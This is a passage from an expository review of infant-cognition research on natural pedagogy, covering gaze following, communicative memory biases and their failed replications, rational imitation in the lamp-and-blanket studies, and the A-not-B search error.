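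A study in Vanuatu found the opposite. For *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals*, Hernik and Broesch (2018) took a portable eye-tracker to the island of Tanna, where caregivers spend less time face to face with babies than Western parents do. They tested 22 babies aged five to seven months in their homes. The videos showed local women, and a voice said "Rewuto" ("Hello" in Lenakel) in either an infant-directed or an adult-directed tone. The babies followed the woman's gaze after the infant-directed greeting but not after the adult-directed one, as Western babies had in a 2008 study.

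The Vanuatu result makes it less likely that the pattern depends on Western habits of play. But these babies were familiar with infant-directed speech, since adults on Tanna also raise and vary their pitch when they talk to babies. The study doesn't rule out the attention account either. The infant-directed greeting was higher and more varied in pitch than the other, and it lasted longer, a difference that Senju and Csibra had removed from their recordings. Hernik and Broesch had no equivalent of the shivering woman, so they couldn't test whether a lively sound that wasn't a greeting would have had the same effect.

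Hernik and Broesch also point out that in some earlier studies of babies around six months old, the babies followed the woman's gaze more when she communicated with them, while in others it made no difference. None of these studies found that babies followed her gaze less.

The largest study to use the 2008 videos doesn't show whether infants need eye contact to follow a gaze. In *The Development of Gaze Following in Monolingual and Bilingual Infants*, Byers-Heinlein, Barr and colleagues tested 93 babies aged six to nine months and 229 aged 12 to 15 months in 11 laboratories across eight countries. They wanted to know whether babies who hear two languages are better at following gaze, and found that they aren't, although older babies are better than younger ones. The researchers left out the version without eye contact because it had no bearing on their question, so the woman looked at the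 baby in every video.

### Expecting to find an object

A baby who has a referential expectation should follow the woman's gaze and expect to find something there. In *Understanding the referential nature of looking*, Senju, Csibra and Johnson showed nine-month-olds a face whose eyes moved towards or away from objects that kept appearing in unpredictable places. The babies looked longer at the face when its eyes moved towards the objects. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (2025) reports that they were sensitive to the match between gaze and object only when the face had first made eye contact with them.

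Marno, Farroni and colleagues (2015), in *Can you see what I am talking about?*, looked for the same expectation in four-month-olds. A woman on a screen looked at the baby and either spoke normally, spoke with the sound played backward, or moved her lips silently. She then looked to one side and vanished, and an object appeared on that side. Thirty babies turned to the object faster after normal speech than after backward speech or silence. In a second experiment, with another 30 babies, normal speech made them faster only if the woman had looked towards where the object then appeared. When she looked the other way or kept looking at the baby, what the baby had heard made no reliable difference.

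Marno and colleagues also measured the babies' pupils, which widen with arousal. While the babies listened, their pupils were about the same size in all three cases, so speech did not seem to make them generally more alert. This gave the researchers the kind of measure Csibra and colleagues had asked for, one that did not depend on gaze following itself. The result does not rule out every explanation based on attention, because a baby might attend more closely to a woman's face without any change in pupil size.

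The woman looked at the baby in all three versions, but babies were not faster to find the object when she moved her mouth silently. Perhaps four-month-olds need more than one signal to form a referential expectation, or perhaps a mouth that moves without sound is strange enough to spoil the effect of eye contact.

### A greeting and a conversation between puppets

Shivering is odd and a cartoon isn't a person, so a better comparison might be a lively social event that is plainly meant for someone else. *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy* (Wu, Tummeltshammer and colleagues, 2014) used one in which two puppets talked to each other.

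Researchers showed eight-month-olds two identical animated cats in opposite corners of a screen, each making the same sound, with a red square flashing around one of them. Later, the babies saw only four empty frames and heard the sound again. In earlier work, babies had watched the cat in the flashing square but had not looked for it afterwards. This time, a woman first appeared in the middle of the screen, looked at the baby and said "Hi baby, look at this!" She never turned towards either cat, so only the flashing square showed the baby where to look.

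After this greeting, 16 babies spent 41 percent of their looking time on the frame where the flashing square had been and where the sound belonged, and 16 percent on the opposite frame, which had held the identical cat. When the researchers introduced new animals and left the woman out, these babies went on learning from the flashing square. Babies who had never seen the woman spent 27 percent of their time on the correct frame, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. Babies who had watched the puppets talk spent 36 percent, and Wu and colleagues judged that they had learned less well than the babies the woman had greeted.

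The difference between 41 and 36 percent is not large, and the puppets may have been distracting. While the cats were on the screen, babies in the puppet group directed 56 percent of their looking at the cat in the flashing square, compared with 69 percent in the greeting group. The puppet group may therefore have learned less because they looked at that cat less. Still, anyone who favors the attention account has to explain why a conversation that interested babies but wasn't addressed to them was less useful than a greeting.

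### Pointing and grasping

By their first birthday, babies see many actions directed at objects, and only some are communicative. A woman may reach for a cup because she wants it or point at it because she wants someone else to notice it. In both cases her arm stretches towards the cup and the baby's eyes follow. If babies just connect a word with whatever they are looking at, they should learn "cup" equally well from either action.

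Pomiechowska and Csibra (2022), in *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds*, showed one-year-olds two unfamiliar objects. A hand pointed at one of them, and a voice named it with a made-up word, as in "A mize. Wow, a mize!" The babies then heard a question containing either "mize" or a new name. In the first second afterwards, they tended to look at the object the hand had pointed at if they heard "mize", and at the other object if they heard the new name. They seem to have taken "mize" as the name of one object and concluded that the new name belonged to the other.

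When the hand grasped the object instead, babies looked afterwards at the object it had grasped, whichever word they heard. This was not because they had paid less attention to the object, since they had looked just as much at the place where the hand was while they heard the word. When Pomiechowska and Csibra then played the same words before the hand appeared, babies learned the name even though the hand grasped the object. The researchers think that the infant-directed voice led the babies to take the grasp as communication, as a host might if a guest spoke to him and then picked up an empty glass.

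The babies in the failed grasping experiment heard the same friendly voice, so addressing a baby at some point during the action can't be enough. The order matters, as we would expect from Csibra's placeholder, which a baby can only fill with something that comes after he learns there is a message. But changing the order also changed the task. A baby who hears a new word while nothing is moving may find it easier to remember, and may connect it with the next thing that happens. Pomiechowska and Csibra also allow that the babies who saw the grasp first might have learned the name with more repetition, or taken it as a word for the action. Each experiment had 16 babies.

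A baby who understands pointing as communication could still take it to refer to either an object or the object's place. *What or where?* (Tauzin, Srdoc and Mueller, 2025) tested which. A woman greeted each 14-month-old by name, put two soft toys on the table and pointed at one. She then swapped the toys while the baby watched and told him it was his turn. A baby who thought she meant the toy should choose it in its new place, while one who thought she meant the place should choose the toy that was there now. Of the 18 babies who showed a preference, 15 favored the place. Giving the toy a name made no difference, with 17 of 21 still favoring the place.

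Tauzin and colleagues suggest that babies take pointing to mean that the most relevant thing is in that direction. They don't think the babies were learning about the left side of the table. Toys don't usually change places after someone has pointed at them, so a direction is normally enough to find the right one. The finding makes referential expectation a little less specific than the theory might suggest. A baby may expect the adult's next signal to lead him to something without expecting it to refer to one particular object and keep referring to that object when it moves.

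In another version, the woman wore opaque sunglasses, spoke in an adult tone and didn't use the baby's name. These babies had no preference between the toy and the place. Tauzin and colleagues argue that if pointing had just made the babies reach towards one side, it would have done so here too. But some of these babies may never have been following the woman's pointing. To take part, a baby had to choose the toy she pointed at twice in a row in a warm-up of up to eight trials, before any swapping. A baby choosing at random would pass almost four times out of five. A woman in dark glasses who speaks in a flat voice is also less engaging, so this comparison has the same weakness as the flat hello.

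### Only when someone addresses them, or more

The claim that six-month-olds follow a gaze only when someone has addressed them now has little support. It rested on a study in which Senju and Csibra found that groups of ten babies didn't follow a gaze without being addressed, and on the similar result in Vanuatu. But babies also followed a shivering woman's gaze, and in the larger study they needed no signal. A narrower claim, that babies don't follow a gaze after hearing a flat adult voice, is still defensible. They might infer from the voice that the woman is busy with somebody else, and so ignore her.

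Babies probably follow a gaze more readily after someone addresses them. They did so in the direct comparisons of 2008, and the studies that disagree mostly found no difference rather than the opposite. But the evidence that eye contact or a lilting voice works better than a dull alternative is stronger than the evidence that it works better than an equally lively act that isn't meant for the baby. The shivering study showed no sign of this second advantage, and the work with puppets showed a small one.

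The two accounts may also present too stark a choice. The 2025 study of gaze and communicative intent predicted that people would see some communicative intent in a face that repeatedly shifts its gaze without making eye contact, and more in one that also makes eye contact. If babies judge by degrees too, a shivering woman might seem slightly more likely than a motionless one to have something to show them. Researchers would then need to measure how communicative each act seems to a baby separately from whether the baby follows the gaze. Otherwise, they would repeat the circular reasoning that Csibra and colleagues complained of.

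Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders (2021), in *Do the Eyes Have It?*, reviewed 77 articles on eye gaze and early language learning. They concluded that eye gaze probably helps babies learn by raising their arousal, attention and memory more than other simple cues do, but that too few studies had compared it directly with non-social cues to be sure. They also suggested that it may become an ostensive signal over the first two years of life. That would fit the ages of the babies in these experiments, since the evidence against any special role for ostensive signals comes mainly from six-month-olds following a gaze, and the clearest evidence for one comes from one-year-olds learning a word. But if babies learn during their first year that eye contact signals a message, that knowledge is not innate, whereas Csibra thinks that part of the code is.

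## Whether infants generalize more from what is shown to them

A baby who follows an adult's gaze to a toy still has to work out what she wants him to learn about it. If she shakes the toy and it rattles, she may want him only to hear the noise, or to learn that toys like this one rattle. According to the genericity assumption, a baby she has addressed will by default conclude that toys like this one rattle.

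"By default" means that the baby can drop the conclusion if there is evidence against it. Babies also generalize from things that nobody shows them, such as hot radiators. So for the claim to hold, a baby who was shown the toy has to be more confident that the next one will rattle than a baby who saw the woman shake it for her own amusement.

### Three ways for a lesson to be general

Suppose a woman bites into an unfamiliar fruit in front of a child and pulls a face. The child could conclude that all fruits of this kind taste bad, that other people would dislike this one too, or that it will still taste bad tomorrow. The theory of natural pedagogy suggests all three, because it treats teaching as a way to pass on lasting, shared knowledge about kinds of things.

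Each of these can be true without the others. A chip in a cup will still be there next week, though other cups don't have it. Everyone in a village may know that the shop is shut today, although it will open tomorrow. The first person to notice that a certain mushroom glows at night knows something about that kind of mushroom that nobody else does.

To test whether a child has learned something about a kind of object, a researcher should therefore give him another object of that kind. To test whether he thinks other people share an attitude, she has to bring in another person. To test whether he expects a property to last, she has to return to the same object later, preferably after something has happened that contradicts the lesson. A child could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

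### Which object it was, or where it stood

In an influential experiment on the genericity assumption, *Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) looked at what babies remember. They started from the idea that a nine-month-old can store only a little about a new object, so what he stores should show what he treats as worth knowing. An object's appearance will help him recognize it later, or recognize others like it, but where it happened to be probably won't.

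The babies watched videos of a woman with an unfamiliar object to one side of her, out of reach. In communicative scenes she looked at the baby, said "Hey baby!" in infant-directed speech and pointed at the object. In the other scenes she kept her eyes on the object, said "What's this?" in an adult tone and tried to reach it. Screens then hid her and the object for a few seconds. When they opened, the object was unchanged, had moved to her other side, or had been replaced by a different one.

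A long look at a change suggests that the babies remember how things were. After communicative scenes, the babies looked longer when a different object had replaced the first, whereas after the other scenes they looked longer when the object had moved.

This result is hard to explain with the attention account. If eye contact and a friendly voice only made babies watch more closely, they should have remembered more of everything, with no obvious reason to forget where the object stood. Silverstein (2020), in *Evaluating the Replicability and Specificity of Evidence for Natural Pedagogy Theory*, considers the experiment the only evidence for the theory's most specific claim that would be hard to explain by simpler mechanisms. Even so, it only partly supports the genericity assumption. A baby who remembers what an object looks like could use that memory to learn about its kind, but the experimenters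 didn't show these babies a second object of that kind to see what they expected of it.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

In *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants* (2019), Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues reported two attempts to repeat the experiment, both preregistered, meaning that they had publicly recorded their plans in advance. In sample videos from one of the original researchers, the woman pointed for 6.8 seconds but reached for only 4.5. Seeing the hand for longer might by itself help babies remember the object, so the team made the two actions equally long in the new videos.

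In the first attempt, the researchers tested 42 nine-month-olds and analysed the looking times of 24, the same number as in 2008. Each baby saw six test videos, one for each combination of scene and outcome. The researchers timed the baby's first look after the screens opened. Babies looked longer at a new object than at an unchanged one (*p* = 0.008), but whether the woman had addressed them made no reliable difference. Their total looking time did depend on the scene, but not as the 2008 result would suggest. After the noncommunicative scenes, they looked least at the object that had moved.

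The researchers also classified each of the 24 babies. Six showed the original pattern, with longer first looks at a new object after communicative scenes and at a moved object after the other scenes, compared each time with an unchanged object. Nine showed only the part about new objects, five only the part about moved objects, and four the opposite of both. If each part were a coin toss, we would expect six of the 24 to show both by chance.

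Silverstein and colleagues then wrote to Csibra and learned that their version had differed from the original in ways they could not have known from the published paper. The screens had hidden the object for three seconds, not the five reported in the 2008 paper. Yoon and colleagues had also excluded any baby who looked away at any point while the screens hid the object, whereas Silverstein and colleagues had excluded only those who looked away while the screens were closing. The original rule would have excluded every baby in Silverstein and colleagues' first attempt.

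For the second attempt, they shortened the wait to three seconds, played music during it, widened the visible gap between the screens and applied the strict rule. They tested 79 babies and kept 24. Of the 55 they excluded, 32 were dropped for looking away. This time the babies' first looks lasted about equally long, regardless of what had happened to the object or which scene had come before.

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that there is no difference, so the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are without an effect and with one. It was 4.12 in favor of no effect, although the paper's summary table gives 5. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 80 percent confident that there is no effect.

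But the babies in the second attempt didn't look longer at a new object or a moved one after either kind of scene. Silverstein and colleagues accept that the method may be too insensitive to measure what babies remember. If so, the second attempt can't show whether eye contact favors one kind of memory over the other. The first attempt is stronger evidence against the theory, because the babies noticed a new object, apparently whether or not the woman had addressed them.

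Silverstein and colleagues consider other reasons for the failure to replicate. They added the objects to their videos digitally, whereas Yoon and colleagues filmed real ones. The new videos may also have been duller, since 70 percent of the babies had to be excluded in the second attempt, compared with 57 percent in 2008. The true effect may also be smaller than the original one. But they point out that the theory gives no reason why such details should matter, and they take seriously the possibility that the 2008 result was a false positive.

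A page in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, lists two failed replications of the 2008 experiment. Both entries have the title of this one paper, so readers shouldn't count them as independent failures.

The eye-tracking results were the most consistent. In both attempts, babies looked more at the woman's face when she was looking and talking to them, and more at her hand when she reached than when she pointed. They hardly looked at the object in either case. So the babies did react to being addressed, although the woman also waved at them in those scenes, which may have caught their eye. In the second attempt, babies also looked slightly longer at whatever the screens revealed after a communicative scene, an effect that raised attention would produce.

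### Changing only the eyes

Okumura, Kobayashi and Itakura (2016), in *Eye Contact Affects Object Representation in 9-Month-Old Infants*, left out the pointing and reaching. An experimenter sat across a table from each of 28 Japanese babies, with a toy to one side. In half the trials she looked at the baby, and in the other half about 30 centimeters above the baby's head. Either way, she then turned to the toy and said "There is a toy." She did this three times before a screen hid her and the toy for five seconds.

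After eye contact, the babies looked longer at a different toy but not at the same toy in a new place. Without eye contact, they looked longer at both. Eye contact therefore made them less responsive to where the toy was, but it didn't help them notice a different toy, which they did without it. Okumura and colleagues suggest two reasons why their babies, unlike those in 2008, remembered the toy as well as its place when nobody addressed them. Babies learn better from live events than from videos, and a failed reach may have made the object's place seem important.

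Adults seem to do the same. Marno, Davelaar and Csibra tested 24 adults in 2014 and 80 more in a later study, *An object memory bias induced by communicative reference* (2016). According to Silverstein and colleagues, the adults remembered both what an object was and where it was when there were no communicative signals, but only what it was when the signals were present.

Okumura and colleagues think that eye contact led the babies to expect general information, but they can't rule out that it simply aroused the babies. Arousal might not improve memory for everything, since a baby excited by a woman's gaze could take in the toy and little of its surroundings. The screen also hid the woman along with the toy, so she could have moved it, and a baby who had just exchanged looks with her may not have been surprised to find it in a new place.

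Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding*, ran a preregistered version of this experiment on video with 36 German babies. A silent woman with a neutral face looked back and forth between an object and either the baby or empty space. After she had looked at them, babies watched a new object for 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 3.9 seconds after she had looked aside. Eye contact made no difference to how long they watched an object that had moved. The planned overall test just missed the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.05002), but the same test on the babies' first looks gave a clear result (*p* < 0.001).

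Another 36 babies watched two women who never looked at them. The women either faced each other or stood back to back, and then both turned to the object. Babies who had seen the women make eye contact watched a new object for 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds after the back-to-back scenes. Surprisingly, the pattern was broadly the same as for babies whom the woman had looked at.

The table shows which changes people responded to in each experiment. For Thiele and colleagues, it uses total looking time, their main measure.

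| Study | Participants | With communicative signals | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 24 infants | New object | New place |
| Silverstein and colleagues, first attempt | 24 infants | New object | New object |
| Silverstein and colleagues, second attempt | 24 infants | Neither | Neither |
| Okumura and colleagues | 28 infants | New object | Both |
| Marno and colleagues | 80 adults | New object | Both |
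| Thiele and colleagues, infant addressed | 36 infants | New object | Neither |
| Thiele and colleagues, infant watching others | 36 infants | New object | Neither |

Thiele and colleagues conclude that babies reliably prioritize an object's identity in communicative scenes, and the results in the third column mostly support this. But the theory is about the difference between communicative and other scenes, and that difference changes from study to study. Eye contact weakened babies' memory for location in Okumura's experiment, strengthened their memory for identity in Thiele's, and seemed to do both in the 2008 study. Thiele and colleagues suspect that babies' memory varies more when nobody is communicating because such situations vary more. That may be true, but this explanation makes the theory harder to refute.

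The babies who watched two women are a different problem for the theory, because nobody had addressed them, yet they showed the bias that is supposed to come from being addressed. A defender could reply that they had overheard a lesson, but that would mean being addressed is not what makes the difference. Thiele and colleagues think the babies were responding to signs that people were attending to something together.

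These experiments don't rule out the attention account, because none of them compared eye contact with an equally striking event that wasn't social. Thiele and colleagues call for that comparison. However, according to *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues*, a review of experiments on how infants take in objects, eye contact improved nine-month-olds' memory of an object only when the adult also looked towards it. Excitement alone is therefore not enough, though excitement plus a hint about where to look might be.

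### Ten-year-olds who remember the opposite

If the bias lasts into adulthood, children should have it too. In *Do ostensive cues affect object processing in children with and without autism?*, Schuwerk, Bätz and colleagues (2019) tested ten-year-olds who watched someone either point at an object ostensively or grasp it without any ostensive signal. Then an object changed location or identity. After the grasp, the children noticed identity changes more than location changes, and they noticed location changes more readily after the pointing. This is the opposite of what natural pedagogy predicts. Children with and without autism did not differ.

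Schuwerk and colleagues conclude that the way we see an action affects what we notice about its object. Perhaps the children noticed what was useful for each action, since a hand has to fit the shape of what it grasps, while pointing mainly shows where to look. This idea fits Tauzin and colleagues' experiment, in which 14-month-olds reached for the place where a woman had pointed and not for the toy. So the difference between pointing and grasping might explain the children's answers without ostension.

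But Okumura and colleagues used a similar idea to explain the opposite result, suggesting that reaching draws attention to an object's place. Perhaps a failed reach does this and a successful grasp doesn't, but someone would have to predict that before seeing the data. A better experiment would use the same hand movement in both scenes and change only whether the person addresses the child. Okumura and Thiele came close by changing only where the adult looked, and the children's results don't directly contradict theirs.

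### Whether the lesson is about a kind

Other experiments come closer to testing whether babies generalize. In *Communicative function demonstration induces kind-based artifact representation in preverbal infants* (2010), Judit Futó, Ernő Téglás, Csibra and Gergely showed ten-month-olds new objects that came out one at a time from behind a screen. Each object did something different when a person acted on it. If babies think these are two kinds of thing, they should expect two objects behind the screen.

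The infants expected two objects, but only if communicative signals accompanied the demonstration. In a further test, a single object appeared twice, with a different function each time, and the infants again expected two. They seem to have assumed that each kind of object has one function, so two functions must mean two objects.

More attention might have helped babies remember what each object did. It is less clear why it would have made them think that one object was two, since babies who looked closely were more likely to see that it was the same object. A supporter of the attention account could reply that communicative signals drew the babies' attention to what the object did and away from how it looked.

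This result is also in some tension with the memory experiments, in which addressed babies are supposed to remember what an object looks like. Here they set aside its appearance and relied on its function. Both results fit the theory if babies remember whatever best indicates an object's kind, and function indicates it better than appearance does. But researchers would have to rank function above appearance in advance, or almost any selective memory could count as support. The babies also seem to have sorted the objects into kinds, but they didn't have to predict what an unfamiliar member of a kind would do.

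### Whether other people would agree

An adult who smiles at a toy could be showing that she likes it or that it is a nice toy. In *Communicating shared knowledge in infancy* (2013), Katalin Egyed, Ildikó Király and Gergely tested which conclusion 18-month-olds draw. An adult showed pleasure at one object and dislike at another, and later someone asked the child for an object. If the adult had addressed the child while showing her feelings, the child tended to assume that a different person would want the object the adult had liked. If she hadn't, the child treated the preference as the adult's alone.

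Increased attention doesn't easily explain this result, because the children learned something in both cases. They had noticed the feelings of the adult who ignored them, since they used those feelings to predict what she herself would want. The ostensive signals changed whether the children took the attitude to be hers alone or shared by other people. Still, a child who has had a friendly adult's attention may like the object she smiled at more, and so hand it to anyone who asks for something.

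The experiment doesn't test whether infants generalize to kinds of objects. A child who thinks everybody likes a particular toy may have no expectation about other toys of that kind. It also doesn't test whether children pass on what adults teach them, as we might expect if they think of it as shared knowledge. In a study in Silverstein's thesis, two-year-olds preferred to show someone else simpler actions over ones an adult had demonstrated pedagogically. But a child may know the proper way to use a toy and still show people an easier way.

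### Whether the lesson lasts

A child who has learned what a tool is for shouldn't change his mind the first time someone uses it differently. Mikołaj Hernik and Csibra examined this in *Infants learn enduring functions of novel tools from action demonstrations* (2015). Babies of about thirteen and a half months saw new tools that each produced a particular result. They learned to connect each tool with its result only when they could understand the result as the goal of the action.

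The researchers then showed the babies evidence against what they had learned. Babies who had seen a demonstration addressed to them held on to the connection better than babies who had merely seen the action. Hernik and Csibra take this as a sign that the first group had learned what the tool was for, not just what had happened with it once.

Raised attention could explain the result of this experiment more easily than those of the other two. People usually remember something better when they attend to it more closely, and a strong memory should withstand a contrary example better than a weak one. To rule this out, researchers would need to make sure both groups had learned the connection equally well before showing them the counterevidence, which might mean showing the action several more times to some of the babies who had merely watched.

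Csibra or Gergely took part in all three experiments. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but after the failure to replicate the 2008 result, a success by researchers with no stake in the theory would be stronger evidence than another from Csibra's or Gergely's laboratory.

### An object that stands for its kind

The sentence "Birds lay eggs" is true although male birds don't. Linguists call such sentences generics, because they describe a kind rather than each of its members. *Nonverbal generics* (Csibra and Rubeena Shamsudheen, 2015) proposes that infants can receive such messages without words. On this account, when an adult demonstrates something with a cup, the infant can take the cup to stand for cups in general, much as the word "cup" does for an older child.

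The proposal would explain several of these findings together. If the object in front of the baby represents its kind, the baby can ignore its location, just as a reader can ignore where a word sits on a page. A generic statement also allows exceptions, as "birds lay eggs" is true even though male birds don't. So a baby who has learned that this sort of tool does a certain job needn't give up that belief when one such tool fails.

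This account is also demanding for a ten-month-old, who has to see the object both as itself and as a stand-in for others. He could get a similar result more simply by learning about one cup and expecting similar things to behave similarly, as animals do when they learn from experience. He would not need to represent the cup as standing for anything else. How widely he should generalize would still depend on why the adult chose that example, which Bayesian accounts of teaching model formally.

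The two views make different predictions about features that an object has but its kind can't have. Suppose an adult greets a baby, holds up a cup with a chipped rim and shows him how to drink from it. A baby who learns by similarity should be a little surprised if the next cup has no chip. A baby who takes the cup as a symbol for cups has no reason to expect one, because the chip is incidental. But to know that, he must already have some idea which features of a cup are incidental, and a baby who has seen only one cup has very little evidence about this.

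## Copying unexplained actions, and the search error of infants who are addressed

A child who watches a woman light a lamp with her forehead can't tell whether using the forehead matters, just as a baby who has seen only one cup can't tell whether its chip matters. Psychologists can see how the child understood the action by giving him the lamp and watching whether he uses his own forehead.

### A lamp and a blanket

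The lamp comes from an experiment that the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff published in 1988. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and touch a box with their forehead, which made it light up. A week later the babies got the box themselves, and 67 percent of them touched it with their heads. None of the babies who hadn't seen the demonstration did this.

It is strange that they bothered, because pressing the box with a hand is much easier, and babies of this age seem to expect others to act efficiently. In earlier work by Gergely, Csibra and others, babies watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. When the obstacle was gone, 9- and 12-month-olds looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it took the straight path.

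Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, suspected that the babies had noticed the adult's hands were free and inferred that using her head might have some advantage. To test this, they had a woman pretend to be cold and ask for a blanket. For some babies she put it round her shoulders and left her hands visibly free, and for others she held it closed with both hands. She then lit the lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 percent of the babies copied her, compared with 21 percent when she was holding the blanket. A preliminary report, *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (2001), gives 75 and 27 percent.

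Gergely and colleagues called this rational imitation. On their reading, a baby considers why the woman used her head, given her goal and what she was free to do. If she was holding a blanket, he sees that her hands were occupied and his are not, so he uses his hand. If her hands were free, he assumes she had a good reason to use her head and uses his too.

The babies who didn't copy the woman hadn't forgotten what she did. In the preliminary report, 6 of the 11 who saw her hold the blanket and didn't copy her pointed at her, often smiling or giggling. Gergely and colleagues suggested that they were trying to find out her reason, or reminding her of her funny action. Every baby in both groups also touched the lamp with a hand, and most of those who used their heads had already lit it by hand, so it is hard to see why they would still have thought the head was the better method.

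Gergely later came to think this explanation fails. In *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), Király, Csibra and Gergely point out that the theory treats copying as rational when babies copy, and not copying as rational when they don't, so no result could count against it. Jacob and Gergely add that a baby can't discover the woman's reason by bowing to the lamp himself, because the light comes on just as it does when he uses his hand.

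### The same bow, but not for the baby

Király and colleagues proposed that the babies copied the woman because she was teaching them. They tested 69 babies aged 14 months with the lamp and the blanket. The woman addressed only some of them, calling them by name and looking at them between bows as they sat across the table from her. The others were playing with a parent about two meters away when she came in without looking at them and rang a buzzer to get their attention. A colleague behind a one-way mirror switched on a hidden light to let her know when the baby was watching, so she never had to look at the baby.

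The babies got the lamp ten minutes later. The babies she had addressed copied the head touch more often if her hands had been free than if they had been holding the blanket (*p* = 0.018). Among those she had ignored, whether her hands were free made no reliable difference (*p* = 0.489). Babies who copied her had watched for about as long as those who didn't (34.4 and 34.1 seconds on average), so longer looking doesn't explain the copying. Watching time didn't differ reliably across the four groups either, although the difference was fairly close to significance (*p* = 0.069).

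Király and colleagues explain the result by what the baby thinks he is being taught. When someone shows him a new object, he expects to learn what it is for and how to use it. If the woman is holding a blanket, the blanket explains why she used her forehead, and he learns only that touching the lamp lights it. If her hands are free, nothing explains why she used her forehead, so he takes using the head as part of the lesson too. He then touches the lamp with his hand and also with his head. In this experiment, every baby used a hand first.

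The babies copied the movement loosely. Of the 28 who copied, three began with a forehead touch, ten used their mouths, others used a nose or a cheek, and eight only brought their heads within ten centimeters, which the researchers also counted. One-year-olds put many things in their mouths, so some of this might not be imitation. But none of Meltzoff's babies touched the box with their heads without a demonstration, and ordinary mouthing wouldn't depend on what the woman was doing with her hands.

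The woman was also in the room when the babies she had addressed got the lamp, but not when the others did, so the first group may have copied to please her. In a second experiment she addressed all the babies, and a week later some got the lamp with her there and others with only their parent. Her presence made no reliable difference to how many copied, but with 45 babies in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

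For the remaining group, the woman gave the same friendly signals and bowed the same way, but stopped two centimeters short of the lamp, so it never lit. These babies copied her much less often. Babies seem to need a result that the action could be a way to achieve, so eye contact doesn't make them copy whatever they see.

Király and colleagues think children learn to use cutlery in the same way, although eating with their hands is easier. But they cite a study by Pinkham and Jaswal in which babies who already knew how to use an object didn't switch to a less efficient way, even when someone addressed them.

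### A distracting blanket

A baby may watch the blanket instead of the woman's head because it is odd to see someone wrapped up to the neck. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, tested this explanation with 58 babies. They repeated the two original versions and added two more. In one, the woman also wore the blanket during five minutes of play beforehand, when she kicked a ball to the baby instead of throwing it. In the other, her hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table.

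| What the babies saw | Babies who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands holding the blanket, after five minutes to get used to it | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Hands free, with smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Once the babies were used to the blanket, they copied the woman as often as if her hands had been free. Rational imitation predicts the opposite, because five minutes of play should have made it even clearer that she couldn't use her hands. The result with the smiley faces was less clear, since 53 percent wasn't reliably different from either original rate.

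A defender could say that a woman who holds on to a blanket through a whole ball game is choosing to, since she could have put it down to press the lamp. But the defender would then have to explain why the babies didn't think the same when she had only just wrapped herself up.

This result is also a problem for Király and colleagues. They dropped the idea that babies think using the forehead is efficient, but they still held that babies don't treat it as part of the lesson when the blanket explains it. Here the blanket explained it, and most babies copied it anyway. They reply to the distraction account that the blanket was just as striking when the woman ignored the baby, yet didn't affect copying then. That reply works only if a fair number of the ignored babies copied her when her hands were free. According to Jacob and Gergely, they mostly didn't, so there was little copying for a blanket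 to prevent.

The distraction account doesn't explain why babies copied a free-handed woman more often when she had addressed them, since the blanket looked the same either way. The effect of address is therefore better supported than the effect of the busy hands. But address may have worked partly by making the demonstration more engaging than an action seen across the room during play.

Paulus and colleagues offered another explanation. Babies put their hands on the table to keep their balance when they lean forward, so they may find it easier to copy a woman whose hands are on the table too. In their experiment, babies copied most often when her hands were on the table, even if she held a ball in each. But babies in Beisert and colleagues' study copied a woman who held her blanket throughout, as long as they were used to it. A later study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able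 to Imitate a Novel Act*, also found that babies could copy an action from memory but found no evidence of rational inference.

### Looking in the old place

Copying the forehead action did the babies very little harm, because they had usually lit the lamp by hand already. Another kind of lesson may lead them to the wrong answer. In a game devised by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, an adult hides a toy under one of two containers, A, and lets the baby find it. After several rounds she hides it under the other container, B, while the baby watches. Babies of around nine or ten months often look under A again.

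Piaget thought the babies didn't fully understand that hidden objects continue to exist. Psychologists now more often blame a weak memory for the new place, or trouble holding back a reach that just succeeded. Babies make the mistake more often when they have to wait a few seconds before searching, which fits both explanations.

The adult in this game usually looks at the baby and talks to him as she hides the toy. Topál, Gergely and colleagues (2008), in *Infants' perseverative search errors are induced by pragmatic misinterpretation*, suspected that this contributed to the search error. They tested three groups of ten-month-olds. The first group played with an adult who made eye contact, smiled and used infant-directed speech. With the second, she sat sideways and neither looked at nor spoke to the baby. With the third, she moved the toy while hidden behind a curtain.

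When the toy was under B, the babies she had addressed went back to A 81 percent of the time. The rate was 48 percent when she sat sideways and 41 percent when she was behind the curtain. These seem to be percentages of searches. *Do Helpful Mothers Help* gives the percentages of babies as 86, 43 and 36. Topál, Gergely and colleagues (2009) reported in *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants* that dogs also make the mistake more often when someone addresses them.

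Topál and colleagues concluded that the babies had taken a game for a lesson. Their argument has five steps:

1. In the usual version of the game, the adult addresses the baby whenever she hides the toy.
2. A baby expects someone who addresses him to show him something that holds beyond the present occasion.
3. After seeing the toy go under A several times, he concludes that toys like this belong under A.
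4. When the adult hides the toy under B, he keeps to this lesson and looks under A.
5. If nobody addresses him, he learns no such lesson and makes the mistake less often.

The experiment directly tests only the last step, and the result fits it. Memory and habit can't explain the difference on their own, because babies in all three groups saw the same toy go to the same places and practiced the same reach.

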